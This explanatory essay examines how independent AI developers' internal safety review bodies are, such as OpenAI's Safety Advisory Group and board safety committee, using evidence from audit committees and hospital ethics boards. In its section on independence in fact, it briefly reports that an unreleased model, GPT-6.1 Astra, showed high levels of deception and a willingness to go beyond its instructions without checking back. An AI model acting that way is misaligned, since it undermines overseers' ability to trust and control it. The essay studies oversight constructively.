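# What makes an AI developer's internal safety review body independent

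## Who reviews a release, and what independence means

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before putting them into use, and several have appointed a committee or an officer to judge the results. A review body is a group inside or attached to an AI developer that examines a model's risks before release and advises or rules on the release. The deployment decision is the decision to put the model into use, either by the public (release) or by the developer's own staff and systems (internal deployment). Developers call some of these bodies independent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described a committee of its board this way since 2024. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed in September 2026, covers board oversight among other subjects.

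Independence is hard to define when the reviewer belongs to the company under review. Hospitals that vet their own medical experiments and boards of directors that check their own company's accounts have had this difficulty for decades, and researchers have studied both. AI developers' committees are newer and work mostly in private, so much of the useful evidence about them has to come from these older cases.

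### The path of a release decision

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Before OpenAI released it two days later, someone had to judge that its protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened, were enough.

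OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules for that judgement. It covers risks of "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would suffice at the Critical level, and the rule was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), published to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who decides.

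The process starts with staff running automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report. Who does this work was disputed in 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

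The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside evaluator. For a model over a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.

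Two of the SAG's instructions favour release. It should try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. It also weighs the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly that it is making it, and stay more protective than the competitor.

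The recommendation goes to what OpenAI calls Leadership, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". The framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so a release that Leadership has approved goes ahead unless the board intervenes.

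### Three kinds of review body

The SAG is a group of company employees who make recommendations. The company's leadership appoints them for one-year terms.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a single staff member accountable for whether the company carries out its own safety policy.

OpenAI's SSC is a board committee whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. This nonprofit controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models.

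A developer can have more than one of these, and many have published little about any of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit, the staff who check a company's own controls. The policies also often left unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. These scores measure what companies have put in writing, so they may overstate or understate how much influence a risk officer has in practice.

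### Ethics boards and audit committees

An institutional review board (IRB) is an ethics board that reviews research on human subjects in the United States. Federal rules require its approval before a study starts if the government funds the research or if the research supports an application for a new drug or device, and many institutions apply the rules more widely. Congress put the system into law in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The investigators had in effect judged their own experiment, and an IRB takes that judgement away from them. It has at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other tie to the institution. They assess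 whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and whether the subjects' consent is real, and they can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it.

An audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, internal audit and outside auditor, addresses a simpler problem than an AI safety review body does. Managers prepare the accounts that shareholders use to judge them. If managers also choose and pay the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep them happy. The New York Stock Exchange began to recommend audit committees after it emerged in 1938 that executives at McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, had invented millions of dollars of inventory without the auditors noticing. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For companies listed on American exchanges, the Act requires every member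 of the audit committee to be independent of management, and it makes the committee, not the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its fee.

The most relevant similarity between these two bodies and an AI developer's committee is that the organisation under review houses the reviewer and usually funds it. A university's IRB consists largely of the university's own professors and runs on its budget, and the university gains grants and prestige from the research that the board approves. A company pays the directors on its audit committee. Some IRBs are separate commercial firms, but the company or institution behind the study still pays their fee. An AI developer that pays for a safety committee also bears the cost when the committee holds back a product.

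### Independence in form and in fact

A review body is independent in form if it meets the written criteria for independence, such as having no members who work for the company. It is independent in fact if it can make unwelcome decisions and have them followed. A body can have one kind of independence without the other, since a committee of outsiders may approve everything managers submit, while a stubborn employee with a secure job may stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

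The SSC has changed mostly in form since it was created. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it. Its members also included five senior staff, among them the heads of preparedness and of safety systems. The committee was to review the company's safety processes, which these people ran. It had finished that review by September, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become "an independent Board oversight committee". The new chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members named were the chief executive of another company, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the staff were no longer listed. This changed who votes, but the committee was still to get its information from briefings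 by company leadership and "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, and it was to exercise its authority to delay a release together with the full board.

Independence in fact is much harder to see from outside, even when a company holds a model back. On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI evidently can stop a launch, but NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to the company, after its researchers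 had voiced concerns, and names no committee.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's executives opposed the GPT-6.1 decision. NPR reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A review body shows its independence when it rejects a release that executives want. This may have been such a case, or everyone may have agreed.

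### A three-step test

For a review body to stop an unsafe release, it has to learn of the danger, it has to vote to stop, and the decision has to hold. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(stopped) = P(told) × P(votes to stop, given told) × P(holds, given the vote)

"Told" means that the warning reaches the members in time and in a form they can understand. The first term therefore covers both evaluations that miss the danger and findings that never reach the committee. The last term covers an executive who overrides the vote and one who waits a month, replaces two members and calls another vote.

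The following numbers are hypothetical and show how the terms combine. Suppose a committee hears of nine dangers in ten, votes to stop the release in 80% of those cases, and has 90% of its decisions hold. It stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65 of unsafe releases, or about two in three. Now suppose a stricter committee votes to stop 95% of the time when it knows of a danger, but hears of only four dangers in ten. If its decisions hold at the same rate, it stops 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.34 of unsafe releases, about half as many as the first committee.

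A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest term. The second committee hears of only four dangers in ten, so it would stop only 40% of unsafe releases even if it always voted correctly and nobody ever overrode it. Effort is therefore best spent on raising the lowest probability. Perfect votes would raise the share of unsafe releases the committee stops from 34% to 36%, while hearing of five dangers in ten would raise it to 43%.

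Written criteria for independence mostly address how members vote. They exclude employees, people who take consulting fees from the company and people with some other stake in the outcome, because such members might vote the wrong way even if they know about a danger. The criteria don't ensure that the evaluation team's worst result reaches the body or that the company follows the body's decision. The law on audit committees and institutional review boards (IRBs) goes somewhat further. An audit committee's control over the outside auditor gives it a source of information besides management, and university officials may not approve a study that the university's IRB has refused.

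Raising one of the three terms can also lower another. Executives who expect a hostile hearing have a reason to bring the committee less, or to bring it late, so a change of membership that raises the middle term could lower the first. Whether this effect occurs, and how large it is, are empirical questions.

The test counts only unsafe releases, so a committee that blocked every model would score very well but be useless. It doesn't measure deterrence either, although engineers may fix a model because they know a committee will look at it. It also doesn't account for unsafe releases that stop because an executive loses confidence in the model before any committee votes.

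### An early list of design choices

A year before OpenAI formed the SSC, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) set out the choices an AI company faces in creating such a body, covering its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The paper defined an ethics board as any collective body "intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". It considered six jobs for the board, including overseeing model releases, advising the directors and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers.

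Schuett and colleagues come closest to the problem of independence when they discuss legal structure. An internal board, made up of employees, gets information easily because its members know the company and the people in it. But senior management can disband it, its decisions are very hard to make legally binding, and its members have little protection if they argue for something unpopular. An external board, a separate legal entity with a contract, is less subject to the company's internal incentives and can have binding powers, but it depends on public information and whatever the company decides to share. On the three-step test, moving the board outside the company should strengthen the second and third terms and weaken the first. They add that few companies are likely to accept an external board with binding powers, because they would have to give up control.

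They argue that a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. They also point out that procedural rules can determine the outcome. A board that needs a very large majority may never manage to adopt a decision, and one that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency. The board also needs money and information. A company that funds the board directly can use the money as leverage, and a company that supplies the board's information can withhold it, delay it or bury it in long documents.

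The paper gives only a few examples. Google shut down an eight-member external council a week after announcing it, following protests over who was on it. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Even impeccable members could not have influenced a decision they were not consulted on. The most developed body in the sample is Meta's Oversight Board, which has 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, paid through a trust that Meta funds several years in advance. It was the only such body the paper's three authors knew of that could make binding decisions, but those decisions concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not whether to release an AI model.

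Schuett and colleagues reason carefully about how each choice might affect risk, but they had no data comparing how often boards with different features made bad decisions. When they ask how much a given arrangement would reduce risk, they usually answer that it depends, and they say that abstract recommendations are very difficult to make. They mention IRBs as a model that a board overseeing releases might follow, but don't discuss how well IRBs have worked. For audit committees, at least, the data for a comparison exist. American listed companies must disclose who sits on the committee, and there is a public record that the committee missed something when a company restates its accounts or a regulator charges it with fraud.

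## What audit committee studies found about outside and expert members

Researchers test whether audit committees work by comparing their membership with the reliability of the companies' accounts. They get the membership from the proxy statement that an American listed company sends its shareholders before each annual meeting. The statement gives every director's recent career, shareholding and significant business with the company. The quality of the accounts is harder to judge, because successfully inflated profits look the same as real ones.

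Some companies are caught and have to restate, or publicly correct, their published accounts, but restatements are rare and many correct honest mistakes. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee...*, found that only 1.2% of 1,122 large American companies outside the financial sector, or about 13, had announced a restatement between 1996 and 1998. About half of those involved fraud. Researchers who want a measure for every company in every year often use abnormal accruals instead.

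### How to calculate abnormal accruals

Total accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow from operations. The two are rarely equal. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in January, the sale counts towards December's profit. If it buys a machine, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Most of the difference is legitimate, but some of it depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and a manager who wants a higher profit can choose a more optimistic estimate.

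Researchers therefore predict what a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat the remainder as a sign of manipulation. The usual method comes from a 1991 article by Jennifer Jones. April Klein, an accounting researcher at New York University, used it in a working paper, Klein (2000), *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, with this equation:

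accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in revenue ÷ assets) + c × (property, plant and equipment ÷ assets) + residual

Dividing by assets at the start of the year makes large and small companies comparable. The researcher estimates a, b and c by fitting the equation to all companies in the same industry and year. The value of b should be positive because growing sales bring more unpaid invoices and more stock. The value of c should be negative because buildings and machines lose value each year, and this depreciation lowers profit without using cash. The abnormal part of a company's accruals is the residual, which is the difference between its actual accruals and those predicted by the fitted equation.

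A hypothetical company has assets of $1,000 million, including $500 million of property, plant and equipment, and total accruals of $60 million. Its revenue grew by $500 million over the year. If a is zero, b is 0.15 and c is −0.08 for its industry, its predicted accruals are 0.15 × 500 − 0.08 × 500 = 75 − 40 = $35 million. Its total accruals are $25 million higher, so its abnormal accruals are 2.5% of assets.

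Most studies ignore whether the figure is positive or negative. Managers sometimes prefer to report a lower profit, for example when they plan to buy the company themselves and want a low price.

A single company's figure is weak evidence of manipulation, because the $25 million could come from a dishonest estimate or from one big customer who paid late. The median company in Klein's sample had abnormal accruals of 4% of assets in either direction, so the company in the example would look unremarkable. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, add that abnormal accruals are only very weakly related to outright accounting violations. The measure is useful for comparing large groups of companies, where late payments and other accidents should roughly cancel out.

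### A majority of outsiders

Klein's working paper covers 687 observations of large American companies in the S&P 500 index in 1992 and 1993. Klein sorted directors into insiders, who work for the company; outsiders, whose only tie to the company is their board seat; and affiliates, such as former employees, relatives of the chief executive and people who do significant business with the company. Outsiders held about 80% of audit committee seats, affiliates 19% and insiders 1.4%.

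After adjusting for size, debt, recent losses and other factors, Klein found that abnormal accruals were about a third lower at companies whose audit committee had a majority of outsiders than at other companies. Klein found no such difference between companies whose committee was made up entirely of outsiders and all the rest. The journal version, Klein (2002), likewise reports the most pronounced effects where outsiders are in the minority. It also reports large increases in abnormal accruals at companies that reduced the independence of their board or audit committee.

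Majority voting could explain a threshold at one half. Three outsiders can outvote two affiliates, and replacing those two as well changes who speaks in the discussion but may not change the decision. Klein also points out that insiders bring knowledge of the company that outsiders lack, so a committee loses that knowledge when it removes its last insider.

The evidence for the threshold is fairly thin, though, because only 13% of the companies, around 90, lacked an outside majority. When Klein moved the cutoff to 40% or 60% in the tests without control variables, the relationship disappeared. Klein took this as a sign that one half is the critical point, but a real effect of outsiders would probably not disappear so abruptly at both a lower and a higher cutoff, and chance could produce the same pattern.

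The largest difference in the working paper was at companies where a non-executive director who owned at least 5% of the shares sat on the audit committee. Abnormal accruals at these companies were about 60% lower. Such directors have their own money at stake. But only 1.7% of companies, about a dozen, had one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Companies choose their own committees

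All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because companies pick their own audit committees, and the companies that pick independent ones may differ in other ways. An honest chief executive has little to fear from a strict committee and may be happy to appoint one. Honest companies would then have both independent committees and clean accounts, even if the committees had no effect.

The bias can also make outsiders look harmful, because a company in trouble may recruit respected outsiders to reassure investors. Badolato and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw data, where companies with accounting violations had audit committees with more financial experts and more prestigious members than companies without violations. They suggest company size as the likely explanation, since large companies attract both prominent directors and accusations of fraud. Researchers can measure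 company size and adjust for it, but they have no such measure of a chief executive's honesty.

This may be why the findings conflict so much. Kim and Klein list several studies in which companies with fully independent audit committees committed less fraud or had fewer restatements, and several others that found no relationship. Studies that use the percentage of independent members have equally mixed results. Broye and Johannes, in *Une décennie de recherches empiriques autour des déterminants de l'efficacité des comités d'audit*, reviewed 143 studies published between 2007 and 2018 and concluded that what makes an audit committee effective is complex.

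There are two competing theories about whether laws requiring outside members help shareholders. One is that managers protect themselves by keeping committees small and friendly, so forcing them to appoint outsiders should help. The other is that each company already balances independence against members' knowledge and available time, so a law that overrides its choice will do harm or have no effect. Correlations can't settle the dispute, but studying a change in the law can help, because the change forces some companies to alter their committees whether or not they are well run.

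### The rule that every member be independent

In December 1999, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new rules requiring companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ to have an audit committee of at least three directors, all of them independent. The exchanges had previously let each board judge who was independent. The new rules excluded current employees, anyone who had worked for the company in the past three years, and close relatives of its executives. They also excluded a director if the director and one of the company's executives sat on each other's boards and helped set each other's pay. NASDAQ also excluded anyone the company paid more than $60,000 for work other than serving as a director.

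Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) made full audit committee independence a federal requirement and tightened the limits on payments to members. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. Nor may a member be an "affiliated person" of the company or its subsidiaries, which broadly means someone who controls the company or is under common control with it. Holding more than 10% of the shares can raise the question of control, so the rule may exclude some of the large shareholders whose presence on audit committees was associated with better results in Klein's data.

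The SEC adopted the detailed rules in April 2003, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers*. The exchanges enforce them through their own listing rules, which may be stricter than the SEC's but not looser, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*. Section 301 doesn't mention past employment, so the three-year look-back period for former employees comes from the exchanges. A finance director who left the company four years ago can therefore qualify as independent, but a professor who advises it for a small fee cannot.

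Kim and Klein used the 1999 rule to test whether full independence helps. In 1998, only 41% of the 1,122 companies they studied had a fully independent committee of at least three people, so the rule required most of them to change their committees.

Kim and Klein first tested whether shares in the companies that had to change rose on news of the rule, as they should have if investors thought it would make accounts more honest. They identified eight dates, from the SEC chairman's first speech on the subject in September 1998 to the final approval, and removed the price movements that the wider market would explain. The average gain across all companies was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that had to change, including those with a history of restatements or high abnormal accruals, did no better than companies that already complied. Companies with only two independent directors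 on the whole board did worse, perhaps because they had to find and pay a third.

Investors can be wrong, so Kim and Klein also compared companies' accounts before and after the rule. They tested whether accounts improved more at the 536 companies that had to change than at the 384 that already complied. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. Restatements became more common in both groups, and Kim and Klein detected no difference between the groups in restatements, fraud or abnormal accruals.

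These results are evidence against a large benefit from full independence, but the tests could easily have missed a modest one. There were so few restatements that a few more or fewer would change the comparison. Many companies were also slow to comply. The share with a fully independent committee rose from 52% in 1998 to 71% by 2002, just before Sarbanes-Oxley. To check whether weak enforcement explained their result, Kim and Klein repeated the share price test on the dates when Congress was debating Sarbanes-Oxley. They again found no gain for the companies that would have to change.

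The most important limit of this evidence is that it mostly shows the effect of moving from a committee with some outsiders, often a majority, to one with only outsiders. Kim and Klein's figures imply that in 1998 the committees with at least one non-independent member were already about 60% independent on average. Klein's earlier work also found no benefit from full independence.

A later change to the listing rules allows a test of independence levels closer to half. In 2003 the exchanges began to require most of a company's board, and the committee that nominates directors, to be independent. *Board Structure and Monitoring* compares companies that had to make their board or nominating committee more independent with companies that already complied. The companies that had to change brought in outsiders because the rules required it, and they became significantly more likely to dismiss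 a chief executive for poor performance, which is among the most unwelcome decisions a board can make.

*Post-Sarbanes-Oxley changes in the composition of boards* (2012) used the same kind of comparison and found that companies forced to change their boards increased audit spending more than companies that had changed their boards earlier. More independent boards may have asked for more checking, but higher spending doesn't show that the auditors caught more.

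### Experts, and whether managers respect them

Outside members can object to a misleading estimate only if they recognise it. Malsch and Couchoux interviewed members of Canadian audit committees and found that many doubted their ability to deal with modern accounts. The Smith School of Business, in *The Illusion of Control at the Heart of Auditing*, reports that these members took their lead from management and the outside auditor. A formally independent committee like this may not be independent in practice.

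Studies give some support to appointing audit committee members who know accounting. *Corporate Governance and Earnings Management*, a 2001 working paper by Chtourou, Bédard and Courteau, compared 300 American companies, some with very high and some with very low abnormal accruals in 1996. Companies with at least one financial expert on the audit committee were less likely to be in the high group, as were companies whose committee had a clear written mandate to oversee both the accounts and the audit. The working paper found no direct benefit from full independence, but fully independent committees that met more than twice a year did seem to do better. Kim and Klein count the revised version, published in 2004, among the studies that link full independence to less manipulation, so the conclusion changed somewhat between versions.

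Chtourou and colleagues also cite an experiment by DeZoort and Salterio in which audit committee members judged a dispute between a company's managers and its auditor. Members with accounting experience and knowledge of auditing were more likely to side with the auditor. Everyone judged the same dispute, so differences between companies can't explain the result. But people with accounting experience may also differ from others in temperament.

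Finding errors in the accounts may not be enough to get them corrected. Badolato and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which found numerous misstatements when it audited the rubbish collection company Waste Management but couldn't get the company to correct them. They suspected that audit committees have the same trouble when their members have less standing than the executives. Sarbanes-Oxley requires companies to disclose whether the committee has a financial expert, and many companies responded by appointing accountants, who tend to be less prominent than the chief executives they replaced on the committee. Between 2001 and 2008 the share of committee members with financial expertise rose from 49% to 60%, while the standing of committees relative to management fell.

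Badolato and colleagues measured standing by counting each person's public company board seats, private company board seats and degrees from elite universities. They compared the committee's average with that of the chief executive and the chief financial officer. A committee had high relative status if its advantage over management was above the median on all three counts. They then searched 29,074 annual observations for accounting irregularities, meaning lawsuits that companies settled and government actions that alleged deliberate misconduct.

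Irregularities were less likely when audit committees combined expertise with high relative status, but expertise alone made no difference. Irregularities affected 2.8% of observations overall, and Badolato and colleagues estimate that high relative status lowered the probability by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The combination was also associated with lower abnormal accruals, although expertise alone had some effect on those. The journal version, Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2014), reports the same pattern.

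The estimate of 0.5 points combines an increase of 2.1 points for high status with a decrease of 2.6 points for high status combined with expertise. The full decrease applies only when every member is an expert. Taken literally, these figures imply that a high-status committee with the typical share of experts, a little over half, would have had slightly more irregularities than a low-status one. This arithmetic is approximate because the model is more complex, but it suggests that prestige helps little, or even does harm, without a great deal of expertise. Board seats and elite degrees are also crude measures of whether a chief executive takes someone seriously.

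Selection could also be a problem here, since prominent people may refuse to join companies with dubious accounts. Badolato and colleagues tested for this and found that a company's estimated risk of an irregularity did not predict how its committee's relative status changed when members joined or left.

Not every study finds that expertise has an effect. *Corporate Boards, Audit Committees, and Earnings Management* compares companies before and after Sarbanes-Oxley and reports that abnormal accruals and two other signs of manipulation varied with the audit committee's size, how active it was and how long its members had served, but not with its composition or expertise.

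### Choosing members for an AI developer's committee

An AI developer that wants its review body to be able to refuse a release has some reason to give outsiders a majority. Outsiders gained a majority on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024, when the company removed Altman and the senior staff from it. If the accounting results are a guide, most of the benefit came from that majority, and little from removing the last insider.

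The audit committee studies offer no guidance on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because none of them measured how a committee of employees performs. Large American companies had almost stopped using such committees to oversee audits by the early 1990s. Employees held so few of the audit committee seats in Klein's sample that the study in effect compared outside directors with affiliated ones.

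An AI developer would probably find it harder than most listed companies did to fill a committee with qualified members who are all formally independent. Many retired accountants have no tie to a given manufacturer, but far fewer people can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was good enough, and many of them work for AI developers or advise them. Even in accounting, about 2% of the companies Kim and Klein studied, including Apple and Costco, used an exemption in the 1999 rule to keep one member who was not independent, citing experience and expertise. A safety committee with an outside majority could likewise keep a seat for an expert with ties to the developer, and there is little evidence that this would weaken the committee.

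The findings on status are harder to apply to AI developers. The effect depended on the committee's status relative to the executives', and the chief executive of a leading AI developer is among the most prominent people in business. A respected professor might have higher status than the finance director of a medium-sized manufacturer, but not higher than Sam Altman. Degrees and board seats may also count for less in AI than experience training large models, which would again favour people who have worked for a developer.

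Expertise and status may also help with only some kinds of failure. Badolato and colleagues repeated their test on restatements that corrected honest errors and found no relationship with expertise, status or the two together. They reason that a formidable committee deters managers who are thinking of cheating, but an honest error involves no one to deter. An AI developer's executives might likewise hesitate to play down a bad test result before such a committee. But if the test missed a dangerous ability and staff sincerely believed the model was safe, these studies give little reason to expect that members with more expertise or status would notice.

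## Members' ties to the developer

Companies listed on American exchanges must keep people with most kinds of financial tie off the audit committee. Institutional review boards (IRBs) let people with ties to drug companies join, but those members must sit out cases that involve their own interests. This looser method would suit an AI developer that can't find enough experts without ties, so its record in hospitals is relevant.

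### The rule for ethics boards

Federal regulations require an IRB to have at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution, personally or through a close relative. The others can all be professors at the institution.

Under a separate clause of the regulations, a member with a conflicting interest in a study may take part in the review only "to provide information requested by the IRB" (Klitzman, 2011, *Members of the Same Club*). A cardiologist who consults for a drug company can explain how the company's drug works, but can't deliberate or vote on its trial. The regulations leave each institution to decide what counts as a conflicting interest and how to identify one.

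### What members and chairs reported

In 2005 Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues surveyed members of institutional review boards at American medical schools and other academic institutions. The results, published in 2006, showed that 36% of members had a financial relationship with industry. About 15%, or 78 people, said that in the past year their board had taken up a study sponsored by a company they had ties with or by one of its competitors. Of these, 23% had never told the board about the tie, and 19% always voted on the study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*, more than 85% of the members surveyed said that colleagues' relationships with companies did not influence decisions.

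In a study published in 2009, Christine Vogeli, Campbell and others put similar questions to 211 IRB chairs at 107 medical schools and research hospitals. The Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* reports that nearly 75% of chairs said their board had a defined process for disclosing industry ties, and 68% said it had a written definition of a conflict of interest. Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts* adds that a third of the boards did not require voting members to disclose their ties.

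Every chair who had dealt with a conflict in the past year said that no conflicted member had voted. Yet about a third of the conflicted members in the earlier survey said they had voted despite a conflict at least once. The chairs may have answered honestly, since they could count only the conflicts they knew about. The two surveys also questioned different people, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the head of an AI developer's committee reports that no conflicted member has ever voted, the assurance is worth little unless someone has independently checked members' interests.

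Campbell and colleagues repeated the members' survey in 2014 and compared 493 respondents with 439 from 2005. About a third still had ties to industry, but they handled conflicts differently. Most of these figures come from Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015):

| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted members who always disclosed the tie | 55% | 80% |
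| Conflicted members who always left the room | 38% | 68% |
| Conflicted members who had voted | about a third | about a quarter |
| Members on companies' paid speaker lists | 14% | 4% |
| Members whose IRB had a written definition of a conflict | 46% | 63% |
| Members who didn't know whether their IRB had a conflict policy | 41% | 32% |

The fall in voting by conflicted members, from a third to a quarter, was not statistically significant. If about 15% of respondents faced a conflict in each survey, each group contained roughly 70 conflicted members. With groups that small, a difference of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 25-point rise in disclosure is well outside that range. Conflicted voting may still have become less common, since surveys this small could miss a real fall of that size.

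Members were also reporting their own breaches of a federal rule, which some would prefer not to admit. None of these surveys measured whether boards that let members with conflicts of interest vote approved worse studies or had more research subjects come to harm.

Removing everyone with ties to the sponsor evidently wouldn't make a board neutral. In a 2014 study, Campbell's team asked members which kinds of bias they had noticed in the way colleagues presented studies, and 8% reported a bias in favour of industry while 14% reported a bias against it. Some of the reported bias against industry may have come from members who had ties to a competitor or distrusted drug companies, and some may have been fair criticism that a colleague mistook for bias.

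### Why disclosure improved more than voting

Disclosure of members' ties is easy to organise. An office can send every member the same form each year and chase those who don't return it. Recusal is harder because the board loses a vote and sometimes its best-informed member, and someone has to decide in each case whether a tie is close enough to matter.

In *IRBs have improved polices regarding COIs, but some problems remain* (2015), Campbell suggests that some members who voted didn't know the rules, and that the need for a quorum may also have led some to vote. He gives the example of a member paid by a company's heart division when the board receives a study from the company's obstetrics division. Universities generally treat this as a conflict, but a member could sincerely think otherwise.

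Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members at 34 institutions and found that members often decided for themselves whether to withdraw from a review. One board told a junior doctor that he could recuse himself from studies by senior doctors in his own department, who might not like his criticism. He kept reviewing their studies and telling them what was wrong, apparently undeterred by his tie to them.

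Other members were less sure that they could be strict with colleagues. One co-chair said the mood was "like a locker room" when an investigator came in to explain his study, and wondered whether a board of strangers would protect subjects better. Disclosure forms rarely cover friendship. Klitzman also found what he calls "indirect financial" conflicts, in which a member's colleagues or institution gain. At one university, researchers wanted to study whether low-paid employees had the same access to health care as highly paid ones. The administration blocked the study, citing the confidentiality of health records, although a bad result would also have embarrassed it.

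An AI developer that relies on disclosure and recusal would do better to have someone other than the member decide whether that member has a conflict of interest. Better disclosure forms alone would probably improve the records more than they would improve how members vote.

### One company behind every case

Recusal is practical in hospitals because the studies under review come from many companies. If an IRB reviews 200 studies a year, five from each of 40 companies, a member who consults for one company sits out five and votes on the other 195.

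Every model that an internal review body assesses comes from the same developer, so a member with a financial tie to that developer has a conflict in every case. A member who withdrew each time would never vote. The developer therefore has to decide whether the tie is acceptable before it appoints the member. Disclosing the tie afterwards lets others discount the member's opinion, but the member still has the same reason to favour a release.

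Recusal can still deal with narrower interests. If a committee were choosing an outside firm to test a model, a member who owned part of one of the firms could leave the room for that decision and return to vote on the model's release.

### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2024) named four of them after Altman left the committee: Zico Kolter, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony. Fortune (2025) still counted four members. The Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026.

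The committee probably has five members as of December 2026. Seligman's membership is the least certain, because Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) mentions the committee in its profiles of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Kolter but not in hers. If she is still a member, three of the five also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company whose models they review. Kolter and Christiano attend that board's meetings as non-voting observers.

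All 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation except Kolter and Christiano are also directors of OpenAI Group. The shared directors include Altman and two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whom the Foundation appointed to both boards in July 2026. In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to make the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance".

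An audit committee's members are all directors of the company, so a seat on the board would not disqualify anyone from serving. But directors of OpenAI Group are also responsible for its commercial success, and they have to switch roles when they review a model.

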